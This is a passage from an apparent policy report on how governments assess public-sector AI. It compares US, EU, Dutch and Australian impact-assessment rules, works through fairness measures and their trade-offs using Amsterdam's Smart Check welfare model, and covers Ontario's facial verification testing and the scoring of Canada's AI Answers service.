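- how long and how often it will use it
- the groups of people it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints

None of the six measures how well the system works. The Act covers that in Article 9, which requires developers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance. This is much closer to an acceptance criterion, but the developer sets the thresholds for the product's general purpose, while the benefits office knows which applicants will be affected by errors and what they could lose.

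The Article 27 duty was due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, came into force. It postponed the obligations for this class of high-risk system to 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. The European Parliament says the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support measures are in place. The Act therefore doesn't yet oblige any public body to complete an assessment, and there is no record of how well Article 27 works.

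The amendments may also make the assessment easier to satisfy. Fazlioglu, in *Rewriting the rules of AI*, describes "greater allowances" for it. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomes the assessment's survival but warns about a provision that lets organisations refer to their data protection assessments, which EU privacy law already requires for risky uses of personal data. EDRi is concerned that organisations will use these as a shortcut and consider only the risks to privacy. They could then miss other harms, such as a benefits tool giving applicants the wrong appeal deadline.

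Under the Act's original 2024 text, an organisation notifies a national regulator of the results but doesn't need the regulator's approval to launch the system. Public authorities also enter a summary of the findings in an EU database, although the public can't see the entries for policing, migration and border control.

### The Netherlands: a structured discussion

Utrecht University developed the Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes (IAMA), or Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), for the Dutch interior ministry in 2021. *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (Digital Government, 2026) announced a second version, whose questions now cover the requirements of Article 27. Agencies can also use it for simple rule-based software. The lower house of parliament passed motions in 2022 and 2023 asking for mandatory assessments. The government has recommended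 the IAMA and explored binding rules for some algorithms.

*Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026) recommends that four to seven people meet in person with a facilitator. The team must include a project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer. It suggests two two-hour sessions and a final one-hour session, with time for legal research before the final one. The form has 68 numbered questions, but a team with a simple rule-based system and clear law to apply can skip 13 of them. The team writes down its answers and the reasons for them.

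The team first discusses the problem the algorithm is meant to solve and the public values it might help or harm. Later, the team discusses which metrics matter most and why, what results would be good enough, and what happens to people when the algorithm is wrong. The team also has to explain how and when it will judge whether the project has succeeded. Precise answers to all of these questions would give the team most of an acceptance criterion, but it can also complete the form with vague answers, such as a promise to watch the results closely.

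The part on fundamental rights is more demanding. If existing law or court rulings don't settle whether an infringement is acceptable, the team rates it as light, medium or serious, based on how important the threatened part of the right is and how far the algorithm restricts it. Suppose the benefits tool sometimes leaves the appeal deadline out of a letter. The chance to appeal is central to a fair procedure, so the team would probably consider it important. If caseworkers catch nearly every omission, the restriction is small and the infringement might be medium. If half the faulty letters reach applicants, it would be serious. To make this legal judgement sensibly, the team needs test data on how many faulty letters get through.

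The more serious the infringement, the more certain the team must be that the algorithm will achieve its goal and that a less harmful method would not. If the team can't justify the infringement, it should go "back to the drawing board". Otherwise it weighs all the interests and writes its advice. A senior official or politician then makes the decision and explicitly accepts or rejects the remaining risks. Gerards and colleagues acknowledge that this weighing can never be fully rational, because it is hard to compare things as different as cost savings and privacy. The same difficulty applies to Canada's questionnaire, which nevertheless adds its points together.

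The method is harder to apply to general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that staff use for many tasks. The assessment needs a clear purpose, and an agency that buys such a model usually can't find out what data the developer trained it on.

### What completed Dutch assessments look like

Blijden and colleagues examined ten completed IAMAs from five government organisations, all using the 2021 version. Each had 57 questions, and the researchers rated the 570 answers as complete, sufficient or incomplete, with a separate label for those they couldn't judge. They also interviewed the organisations. Four assessments were of high quality, with full, well-argued answers to most questions. The other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often just a few keywords.

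The teams did best on how they would use the algorithm, where 18% of answers were incomplete. The figure was 27% for its purpose and legal basis, 35% for fundamental rights and 39% for the algorithm and its data. Three of the ten assessments never made clear what problem the algorithm was supposed to solve. When asked how good the data was, some teams named the person who checks it. In the rights section, the teams most often fell short on whether the algorithm was necessary, usually because they hadn't looked into alternatives or ways to reduce the harm.

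The interior ministry invited dozens of organisations to take part, and those that volunteered may have been more confident about their work than the rest. The researchers judged only whether the answers fitted the questions and were consistent with each other, so a complete answer could still be false.

The study offers some support for EDRi's concern about data protection assessments. The organisations also supplied six privacy assessments, all of reasonable to excellent quality. Staff knew privacy law better than other rights and had guidance from regulators on how to apply it. A thorough privacy assessment could accompany a hastily completed IAMA. If organisations can refer to their privacy work under Article 27, they will reuse what they already do well, and their weaker assessment of other rights may get even less attention.

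### Australia: the highest risk sets the rating

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which sets digital policy for the federal government, made AI impact assessments compulsory in a policy published on 1 December 2025. Agencies have until 15 December 2026 to implement the requirement. The deadline for existing uses is 30 April 2027, according to the DTA's *AI use case impact assessment*. According to Australian Government Architecture's *AI impact assessment tool*, the requirement applies to non-corporate Commonwealth entities. These are mostly departments and other bodies that are legally part of the federal government.

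Many agencies have had little time to prepare. The Digital Transformation Agency's *About the AI impact assessment tool* reports that 21 agencies tried out a draft of the tool in 2024. Australia's federal social services department described its process for assessing AI uses as still "in development" in a statement, and its target was 1 December. ANU Cybernetics, at the Australian National University, has a copy of the statement dating from June 2026.

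The Australian policy covers more systems than the US rules for high-impact AI. It applies to any AI that an agency designs to use personal data, that materially influences administrative decisions, or that could deal with the public without human review. The benefits letter tool would be covered because it reads applicants' letters. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* exempts early experiments only if they don't commit the agency to anything, risk harming anyone, or create privacy or security risks. A US pilot, by contrast, can be exempt even if it affects real applicants.

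Under the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), an officer rates eight kinds of risk by how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, and the highest rating becomes the overall rating. If the officer is unsure between two ratings, or colleagues disagree, the higher one applies. These rules avoid two problems with Canada's scoring, in which a low score in one area can offset a high score in another and an unknown risk gets the lowest score. The Australian ratings still depend on the judgement of the agency doing the assessment, so an officer can lower a rating by judging a serious harm to be unlikely.

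If every risk is low, a second officer can approve the use without further assessment. Otherwise the agency must complete a full assessment, change the project until the risks are low, or abandon it. For a high-risk use, it must also put a board or senior executive in charge, report the use to the DTA and review it at least once a year. The duty to report begins once the agency has decided to deploy the system, and the policy gives the DTA no veto.

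Of the four, only the Australian guidance uses the term "acceptance criteria". These should be "specific, objective and verifiable" and state the conditions under which a potential harm is adequately controlled. For fairness, agencies should set such criteria and plan how to intervene or switch the system off if it fails them. For testing in general, agencies need only "consider" criteria, and an agency that hasn't tested its system can describe what it plans to test. The agency must finalise the assessment and apply the agreed safeguards before launch, but the guidance doesn't set a test result that the system must achieve. The government's separate technical standard calls for tests against metrics defined in advance, so an agency that follows both documents should have a testable criterion.

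### The four designs compared

| | United States | European Union | Netherlands | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Numerical score** | No | No | No; infringements of rights are light, medium or serious | No; the highest risk sets a low, medium or high rating |
| **Test evidence** | Required, with no pass mark | Not part of Article 27; developers must test | Team must say which results are good enough | Criteria encouraged; the technical standard calls for tests |
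| **Does a failure stop the launch?** | Agency must stop a use that skips a practice, unless it has a waiver | Article 27 sets no failing result | Team should redesign; a senior official or politician decides | Agency must apply agreed safeguards first, then decides |
| **Who checks** | A reviewer inside the agency | A national regulator receives the results | The team and the official who decides | An approving officer; a board or executive if high-risk |
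| **What the public sees** | Inventory and summaries of waivers | Summary of findings, with exceptions | Whatever the agency chooses to publish | No duty to publish the assessment |
| **Status in December 2026** | Deadline passed in April 2026 | Starts December 2027 | In use, recommended | Deadline 15 December 2026 |

None of the four requires an agency to publish an expert review of the system, or a summary of one, before launch, which Canada generally requires at Level II and above. The US design is the hardest for agencies to ignore, and the Dutch one has the best questions. A better design than either would combine the Dutch questions about what results would be good enough with a US-style duty to stop using a system that doesn't achieve them.

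### Are the assessed impacts the real harms?

The main scholarly criticism of these assessments is *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), by Jacob Metcalf and colleagues. They studied the history of impact assessment in other fields and argued that assessors construct "impacts". People experience harms, such as losing their home after a benefit stops. An institution turns some of these harms into categories it can record and manage, and calls them impacts. An impact is therefore a proxy for harm. Which harms become impacts depends partly on who does the assessment and who can demand changes as a result.

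Metcalf and colleagues warn that agencies may choose impacts that are easy for them to understand but far removed from the harms people suffer. They recommend defining impacts to match those harms as closely as possible, with the help of the people affected.

Canada's visa triage system fits this criticism because its assessment found almost no effect on rights, while applicants worried about delays. In the broader Dutch evaluation, four of the ten assessments had incomplete answers about effects on citizens, and teams often described those effects from the organisation's point of view. Interviewees also said that discussions of rights sometimes moved quickly to the rights the algorithm would benefit. These findings show that assessors had trouble seeing the algorithms as a citizen would, though they don't show that the algorithms harmed anyone.

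Andrew Selbst, a law professor, is more hopeful in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), although he expects many assessments to be poor. He gives assessments two goals. The first is to make organisations consider harms early enough to prevent them. Selbst, who writes mainly about private companies, thinks this will be hard because companies know more about their systems than any regulator and want to avoid costs and lawsuits. The second is to create records that policymakers can learn from, which can work even if compliance is patchy. Over time, routine assessments may also change what staff consider normal practice.

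Two Dutch studies provide some evidence of this change. All five organisations told Blijden and colleagues that the IAMA had started an ethical discussion, which had happened much less or not at all before. Two were trying to hire a data ethicist, and several were setting up a standard process. An earlier study of 15 assessments found that participants were sceptical beforehand and pleasantly surprised afterwards. So an assessment that looks poor on paper may still have done some good. However, this evidence comes from people describing their own work, and neither study compared the assessed algorithms with similar unassessed ones. Some organisations also assessed algorithms already in use. They likened this to overdue maintenance because they could change much less by then.

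Selbst's second goal requires that people outside the agency can read the records. The Dutch researchers obtained only ten assessments, and had to promise not to identify the organisations. US and Australian agencies can keep theirs private. Canada publishes its assessments, and the study of its visa system relied on one of them. By Selbst's reasoning, an imperfect assessment that the public can read may be worth more than a careful one that is kept private.

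Agencies could also produce better evidence on whether assessments prevent harm. The Australian tool includes a log of revisions, and the Dutch form has a space for action points. If agencies published the changes each assessment led to, such as a dropped feature, a tighter limit or a cancelled project, researchers could count them and check whether errors fell.

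## Fairness: choosing a measure and a limit

None of the impact assessments in Canada, the United States, the EU, the Netherlands or Australia sets a limit on how differently a system may treat different groups of people. An agency that promises fair treatment has to choose which difference to measure and how much to accept. Amsterdam faced both choices with Smart Check, an algorithm for screening welfare applications. The city began designing it in 2019, tried it on real applicants in 2023 and stopped the project that November. It gave journalists the code and the test results for each group, so outsiders can follow its reasoning in unusual detail.

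### What Smart Check was for

Caseworkers in Amsterdam screen welfare applications and send doubtful ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon applicants to city hall or visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and applicants may be waiting for money while they are investigated. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening from caseworkers.

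The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports describes the city's aims for Smart Check in its analysis *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city wanted fewer investigations, with more of them ending in a rejected application. It also wanted Smart Check to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and to do better than caseworkers. As described there, the aims did not specify how much improvement would be enough.

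The model calculated a risk score from 15 features of each application, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can reveal ethnicity. They chose a type of model that lets people see how it reaches a score. If the score was above 0.56, Smart Check flagged the application as "investigation worthy".

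The developers trained the model on about 3,400 previously investigated cases, each labelled as having been worth investigating or not. The city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation. A flag therefore counted as "correct" if it matched the judgement of city staff. Whether that judgement captured real errors by applicants is a question of construct validity.

### The table of right and wrong flags

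Data scientists use a confusion table to show the two ways a system that flags people can be right and the two ways it can be wrong. The one below shows what the percentages from Lighthouse Reports imply for the first version of Smart Check, per 1,000 applicants in each group.

| | Investigation warranted | Investigation not warranted |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | True positives: 209 Dutch, 354 non-Dutch | False positives: 137 Dutch, 177 non-Dutch |
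| **Not flagged** | False negatives: 261 Dutch, 243 non-Dutch | True negatives: 393 Dutch, 226 non-Dutch |

Each fairness measure compares a different fraction of this table between groups. TP, FP, TN and FN stand for the four results.

| Measure | Formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / everyone | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
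| False positive share | FP / everyone | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | about 44% | about 59% |

The model flagged non-Dutch applicants far more often. Among applicants whose applications were in order, non-Dutch applicants had a 44% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants. But the false discovery rate, the share of flags that were wrong, was higher for Dutch applicants. A supplier could truthfully cite that rate as evidence that the model treated Dutch applicants more harshly.

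These figures probably don't describe ordinary applicants. They imply that 47% of the Dutch cases and 60% of the non-Dutch cases warranted an investigation. Those shares are close to the share in the training data, where more than half the cases had the label, and far above the roughly 7% of beneficiaries whom caseworkers flagged. The table is more useful for seeing how the measures conflict than for estimating how many people in Amsterdam would have been flagged.

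The names of the measures are also not always used consistently. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), a guide for its own developers, labels the formula for the share flagged "positive predictive value", a term that normally means precision, the share of flags that are correct. An acceptance criterion for fairness should therefore give the measure's formula as well as its name.

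### Why the city chose the false positive share

The handbook includes a decision tree, developed at the University of Chicago, for choosing a measure. One branch separates systems that help people from those that could hurt them. If a system offers a subsidy, the people it harms are those it overlooks, so the developer should compare false negatives across groups. If it sends investigators, the developer should compare false positives. The developer then chooses whether to count false positives as a share of everyone in the group, of the people flagged, or of the people who should have been left alone.

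Amsterdam used the false positive share, which counts the people wrongly flagged as a share of everyone. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city had considered the harm of needless investigations and wanted to spread that burden evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought this measure was mainly about the efficiency of the model's predictions.

The false positive share is also easier to calculate. The city only has to investigate the people the model flagged, then divide the number wrongly flagged by the size of the group. To calculate the false positive rate, it would also need to know how many of the people the model didn't flag had applications in order.

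But the false positive share can differ between groups simply because they differ in what share of cases warrant investigation. Suppose the city had ignored the model and picked 40% of each group by lottery. About 53% of the Dutch cases in the table were in order, so the lottery would have wrongly selected 21% of all Dutch applicants. Only 40% of the non-Dutch cases were in order, so it would have wrongly selected 16% of non-Dutch applicants. By the city's measure, the lottery would be biased against the Dutch, even though every applicant had the same chance of being picked. The effect is much smaller if few cases in either group warrant investigation, as is likely among ordinary applicants.

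The same property can hide a difference that matters to applicants. If the city had cut the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.70%, equal to the Dutch figure, a non-Dutch applicant with a correct application would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant. For a system that can send investigators to someone's home, the false positive rate seems the better main measure, because it measures how often people who did nothing wrong are flagged.

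There is also a legal argument for comparing the total share of each group that is flagged. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, explains that under Dutch equal treatment law a check prompted by risk profiling is a disadvantage in itself, even if it leads to no penalty. Researchers call it demographic parity when the share flagged is the same for each group.

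### Reweighting the data

In 2022 the city tested the first model on applications from the previous year. Staff reinvestigated the cases it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

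The team tried to fix this by reweighting the training data, which changes how much each past case counts when the model learns. Among cases labelled as worth investigating, the team gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one, and it did the reverse among the other cases.

An invented example shows why this could work. Suppose there are 100 Western cases, 40 of them investigation-worthy, and 100 non-Western cases, 60 of them investigation-worthy. A model trained on these cases will tend to give higher scores to features common among non-Western applicants. Counting each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as about 0.83 gives both groups 50 investigation-worthy cases. Weights also bring the remaining cases to 50 in each group. Nationality then no longer predicts the label in the weighted data, so the model is less likely to learn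 from features that stand in for nationality.

On the test data, the method met the city's goals. Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share, and internal tests showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. However, the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The gap in the false positive rate between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't examined, also grew substantially.

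Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that correcting the results for migrants as a whole would not guarantee fair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular neighbourhoods. The Participation Council, which represents people on benefits, had persuaded the city to drop age and use fewer variables, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. It wrote that using an algorithm on everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

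### The pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through Smart Check in mid-2023. The bias came back in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model also sent more people to investigators than before, and it was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

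Lighthouse Reports has a plausible explanation for the extra investigations. More than half the training cases were worthy of investigation, a far higher share than among real applicants, so the cut-off of 0.56 was probably too low, and the city could have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

Some of the difference may have been chance. Suppose the pilot had 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a 22% increase. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −1 to +5 percentage points, so there might be no real difference. If the shares were 20% and 24.4%, also a 22% increase, the interval would just exclude zero.

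The pilot also made it harder to compare the model with the staff it was meant to improve on. According to Lighthouse Reports, Smart Check fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, which left the city without a comparison. The Pulitzer Center gives a somewhat different account, in which a human also reviewed each application.

The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another 12 months of testing. But he acknowledged that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating, and the responsible alderman ended the project. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

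*Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the Algorithm Register, may give the public the wrong impression. The entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the system as out of use. But it still describes the model as fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics and better than staff at choosing cases, and it doesn't mention the pilot's findings.

### Why the measures conflict

The disagreement between the measures isn't a peculiarity of Smart Check. It follows from a short piece of algebra.

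Let *p* be the base rate, the share of a group whose cases warrant investigation. TPR is the true positive rate, FPR the false positive rate and PPV the precision, which is one minus the false discovery rate. As shares of the whole group:

- true positives = *p* × TPR
- false positives = (1 − *p*) × FPR

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, so for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. If precision is 60%, for example, there are two wrong flags for every three correct ones. Therefore:

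(1 − *p*) × FPR = *p* × TPR × (1 − PPV) / PPV

Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*) gives:

**FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR**

The Dutch figures fit the formula. The false positive share was 13.70% and the false positive rate 25.86%, so 13.70 / 25.86, or 53%, of Dutch cases did not warrant investigation, and *p* is 47%. Correct flags made up 34.58% − 13.70% = 20.88% of the group, so the true positive rate is 20.88 / 47, or about 44%. Precision is 60.4%. The formula gives 0.887 × 0.656 × 0.444, or about 26%, which matches the false positive rate.

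Suppose the city had built a model with the same precision and the same true positive rate for both groups. Only the base rate in the formula would then differ. For non-Dutch applicants, *p* / (1 − *p*) is 1.48 instead of 0.89, so their false positive rate would be about 43%. The model would be equally good at finding problems in each group, and its flags would be equally reliable, but non-Dutch applicants with nothing wrong would be much more likely to face an investigation.

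### What the impossibility results prove

Alexandra Chouldechova published this formula in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), a paper about tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend. The formula shows that if two groups have different base rates and a tool has the same precision for both, the groups cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. The exceptions are a tool that never flags anyone wrongly, which is out of reach, and one that never flags anyone correctly, which is trivial.

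Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions. The score should be calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the people who score 0.3 warrant investigation. People who warrant investigation should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who don't. All three conditions can hold only if the two groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

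The proof rests on the fact that if the score is calibrated, the average score in a group equals the group's base rate, *p*. If *a* is the average score for people in the group who warrant investigation and *b* is the average for those who don't, then *p* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, which rearranges to *p* / (1 − *p*) = *b* / (1 − *a*). If *a* and *b* are the same in both groups, *p* must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.

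Both results are about removing several gaps completely. Lighthouse Reports goes further and incorrectly claims a mathematical guarantee that, when base rates differ, reducing the gap in the false positive rate will widen the gap in the false discovery rate, the share flagged, or both. The first model's figures provide a counterexample. Suppose the city had cancelled a random quarter of the flags on non-Dutch applicants.

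| Gap between the groups | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 points | 5.2 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 7.1 points |
| False positive share | 4.0 points | 0.4 points |
| True positive rate | about 15 points | about 0 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 6.3 points |

Four of the gaps shrink and none grows. The false discovery rate stays the same because cancelling flags at random removes correct and incorrect ones in equal proportion.

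Amsterdam couldn't have used this method because it would treat people differently by nationality, which Dutch law generally forbids. It would also discard a quarter of the correct flags on non-Dutch people. But better data or features can sometimes narrow several gaps at once, so an agency that assumes every improvement must cause an equal problem elsewhere may give up too early. Reweighting widened the gap in the false discovery rate in Amsterdam, but another model or method might not.

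### Choosing the limit

After choosing a measure, the agency has to decide how large a gap between groups is acceptable. There was no widely accepted way to do this when the City of Amsterdam wrote its handbook. The handbook advises developers to agree on a limit with the people concerned. It also mentions the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from American employment law under which a selection process is suspect if one group's success rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's rate.

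The rule is easy to apply but gives odd results. In the first Smart Check model, 65.4% of Dutch applicants and 47.0% of non-Dutch applicants avoided a flag. The ratio is 72%, so the model fails. If the city looked only at wrong flags, 86.3% of Dutch and 82.3% of non-Dutch applicants avoided one, so the ratio would be 95% and the model would pass easily. But if the city used the same data to compare the rates of wrong flags, 13.70% against 17.68%, the ratio would be 77% and the model would fail again.

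A newer Dutch guideline combines a simple fairness measure with a duty to explain deviations. In 2026 the national standards body published NTA 8047, a method for testing profiling algorithms that 35 organisations helped to write. TNO, the Dutch research organisation that contributed technical expertise, describes demographic parity as one of the guideline's minimum requirements in *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026). If 10% of the population has a migration background, for example, roughly 10% of the people an algorithm selects should too. An agency that finds a significant deviation must justify it or change its approach.

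This is a sensible starting point because the agency can check it without knowing which flags were correct. However, the guideline is voluntary, and Digital Government's *Technical agreement on testing profiling algorithm now available* (2026) explains that the guideline is meant for systems outside the EU's AI Act, such as simple rule-based ones. The agency also still has to decide what counts as a good justification, which is the hardest part.

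Weerts doubts that any number could settle that question. A court would ask whether the aim is legitimate, whether the algorithm is suitable for achieving it, and whether a less harmful method would do. In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in the university's news magazine, Cursor, Weerts adds that an algorithm can be made to select equal numbers of men and women in countless ways, many of which have nothing to do with the reason for wanting equality. So passing a fairness test can't prove that a system is lawful, though a failure is still a good reason to stop and find out the cause.

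The limit also has to allow for uncertainty. De Koning could not have used any test to say "definitely" that Smart Check didn't discriminate, because a sample never rules out a small difference. Checking whether a gap is statistically significant isn't enough either. Weerts notes that with thousands of people in each group, a difference of a tenth of a percentage point can be significant without mattering to anyone.

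A workable criterion might require the whole 95% confidence interval for the gap in false positive rates to lie between −5 and +5 percentage points. Suppose the test includes 800 people from each group who should not be flagged. A model with a true false positive rate of 10% in both groups would pass about five times in six. An agency that thinks five points is too generous can choose a lower limit, but it will need to test more people.

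### Finding the errors

All the error measures depend on knowing which cases warranted investigation. Agencies often know this only for people they have investigated. Weerts points out that without further assumptions, such records can't provide reliable false positive or false negative rates. For instance, if caseworkers rarely investigated homeowners, the records will contain few errors by homeowners, however many they made.

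Investigating a random sample of applications, including ones that nobody suspects, would solve the problem. Several of the 14 data professionals Weerts interviewed in and around the Dutch public sector described obstacles to this. Inspectors dislike checking people who are almost certainly in order, and the sample has to be very large when errors are rare. If 5% of applications warrant investigation, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 50 such cases. If the model missed 20 of those 50, the confidence interval for its miss rate would run from roughly 27% to 54%. Splitting the sample by nationality would leave even fewer cases for each estimate.

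A random sample also burdens the people in it, since most of them will be checked for no reason. The agency can reduce that burden by reviewing the paperwork first and visiting people at home only when it has a specific doubt.

To compare groups, the agency must know which group each person belongs to. Age and sex are usually on file, but European privacy law generally forbids agencies to process data such as ethnicity and sexual orientation, with narrow exceptions. Some of the professionals told Weerts that it can take years to find out whether they may use information their organisation already holds. An agency may be able to work with the national statistics office, which has legal powers to use sensitive data for research. Amsterdam let the journalists check its results without giving them personal records. They designed the tests, and the city ran them and returned only totals for each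 group. By contrast, Sweden's social insurance agency refused to disclose its model's code or input variables, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine*.

### Ontario's test of 214 people

The Document Verification Service in Ontario, Canada, shows what can happen when an agency relies on its supplier for this evidence. People use the service to prove who they are online before they use government services. They record a live video, smiling or moving their face to show that they are real, and facial recognition software compares the face with an identity document. The province expects to extend the service to social assistance and health programmes, where an error could then keep someone from a benefit before any official has looked at the application.

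Ontario's rules require ministries to choose AI systems that developers have trained and tested on representative data. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined two test reports from the supplier. The 2022 report covered 214 people, a group it described as "too small" and not diverse enough to represent Canadians. A 2023 test of whether the software could detect fake faces included only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. The ministry had not challenged either report. At the time of the audit, it had no plan for more representative tests or for monitoring bias after launch.

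If the software had correctly recognised all 214 people in the test, the province could be 95% confident that the software's true overall failure rate was below about 1.4%. But the province also needs to know whether the software works for each group, and every group is much smaller than 214.

If the test had included 20 people from one ethnic minority and the software had recognised all of them, the supplier could report a failure rate of 0% for that group. Yet by the same arithmetic as for the benefits letters, the true failure rate could still plausibly be nearly 14% (0.86^20 is about 5%), enough to turn away about one person in seven. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 2%, the supplier would need to test 149 people from that group without a failure.

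Comparing two groups takes even more people. If the software fails for 2% of one group and 4% of another, a test needs about 1,140 people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A supplier that "found no significant difference between groups" may simply have tested too few people to find one.

The ministry agreed with the auditor's recommendation to validate suppliers' tests. It replied that it had since planned a phased launch with tests on diverse users, and that people could use other channels, such as going in person. These alternatives limit the harm when the software fails, if they are quick and close to home. But the ministry gave no new failure rates and didn't say how many people from each group would take part in the tests. It also mentioned restricting AI systems to approved data sources, which may help a chatbot but does little for software that compares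 faces.

### Compared with whom?

Before the pilot, Amsterdam measured bias in its own caseworkers' decisions as well as in the model's, which few agencies do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women. The first model had shown the opposite pattern, but the pilot showed the same one as the caseworkers. The city had promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

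Other Dutch evidence suggests that human selection can be far more uneven than that. According to research that Weerts cites, staff at DUO, the national student finance agency, chose students with a non-European migration background for home visits six times as often as those with a Dutch or European background.

When Amsterdam ended the pilot, it went back to relying on caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, found this hard to accept because the old process had biases of its own. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials. That's a fair question, but the pilot's results were a good reason to stop under either standard. Smart Check had led to more investigations without finding problems much more reliably, so keeping it would have meant accepting a new bias for almost no benefit.

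Besides keeping the caseworkers or replacing them with a model, a government can check people at random or check everyone. Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* reports that a Dutch state commission wants the government to give up data-driven profiling and use one of these two methods. Random checks give everyone the same chance of selection and produce the unbiased records needed to measure errors, but they waste more effort. If 5% of applications warrant investigation, about 950 of every 1,000 random checks will find nothing, while nearly half of the investigations that Amsterdam's caseworkers start find something.

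An agency that wants to know whether a model would be fairer than its staff can run the model silently for a few months while caseworkers make the real decisions. Investigators would then judge the cases flagged by either the model or the caseworkers, plus a random sample of the rest, without knowing which cases had been flagged or by which. That would show how often the model and the caseworkers are wrong about each group. If neither meets the limit, the agency would have reason to change how its caseworkers choose cases too.

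## Service quality: measuring whether answers are right and useful

Amsterdam evaluated its welfare model by comparing each flag with city staff's judgement. A service that answers questions from the public also needs someone to judge whether each answer is right, but a correct answer can still be useless to the person who asked. Canada's AI Answers, a question-answering service for the federal website Canada.ca, shows how much accuracy and usefulness can differ, because its developers have published figures for both, as well as for user feedback.

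### How AI Answers produces an answer

The Canada.ca Experience Office, the federal team behind AI Answers, receives over 3,000 comments a day through the site's feedback tool, many from people who can't find what they need. Visitors type a question into AI Answers and get a reply of up to four sentences, with one link to a government page. In a published example, someone asked why their Old Age Security, a federal pension, kept arriving by cheque when their tax refunds went straight to the bank. AI Answers replied that the two programmes don't automatically share bank details, so the person had to sign up for direct deposit separately.

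The software first blocks questions that contain personal details, threats or attempts to manipulate it. According to the documentation for a 2025 prototype, *React app for learning and ux research for gen AI applications*, a small language model then uses search results to work out which department is responsible, and a larger model writes the answer from those results and the department's instructions. The larger model also downloads any page that is new or unfamiliar to it. In the trials, the main model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

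Visitors to Canada.ca AI Answers can ask only three questions per conversation. *Canada.ca AI Answers wasn't built in a day* (2026), a draft blog post by the Canada.ca Experience Office, explains that longer conversations made the model rely more on its training data and less on government pages.

### How experts score an answer

Lisa Fast, the system's architect, argues in *Sentence by sentence* that one wrong sentence in an otherwise correct answer can lead to a missed benefit or a botched application. Experts therefore rate each sentence separately, along with the link.

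The prototype's documentation gives a scoring formula, although there seems to be no complete public rubric. The average sentence score makes up 75% of the total and the link score makes up 25%. If a correct sentence or link earns 100 and a wrong one earns 0, a four-sentence answer with one false deadline and a correct link would score 81, while an answer with four correct sentences and a bad link would score 75. The formula would therefore penalise the bad link more than the false deadline, although the deadline could lead someone to lose a benefit. The invented benefits office's rule, under which any such mistake makes the whole reply wrong, would avoid this.

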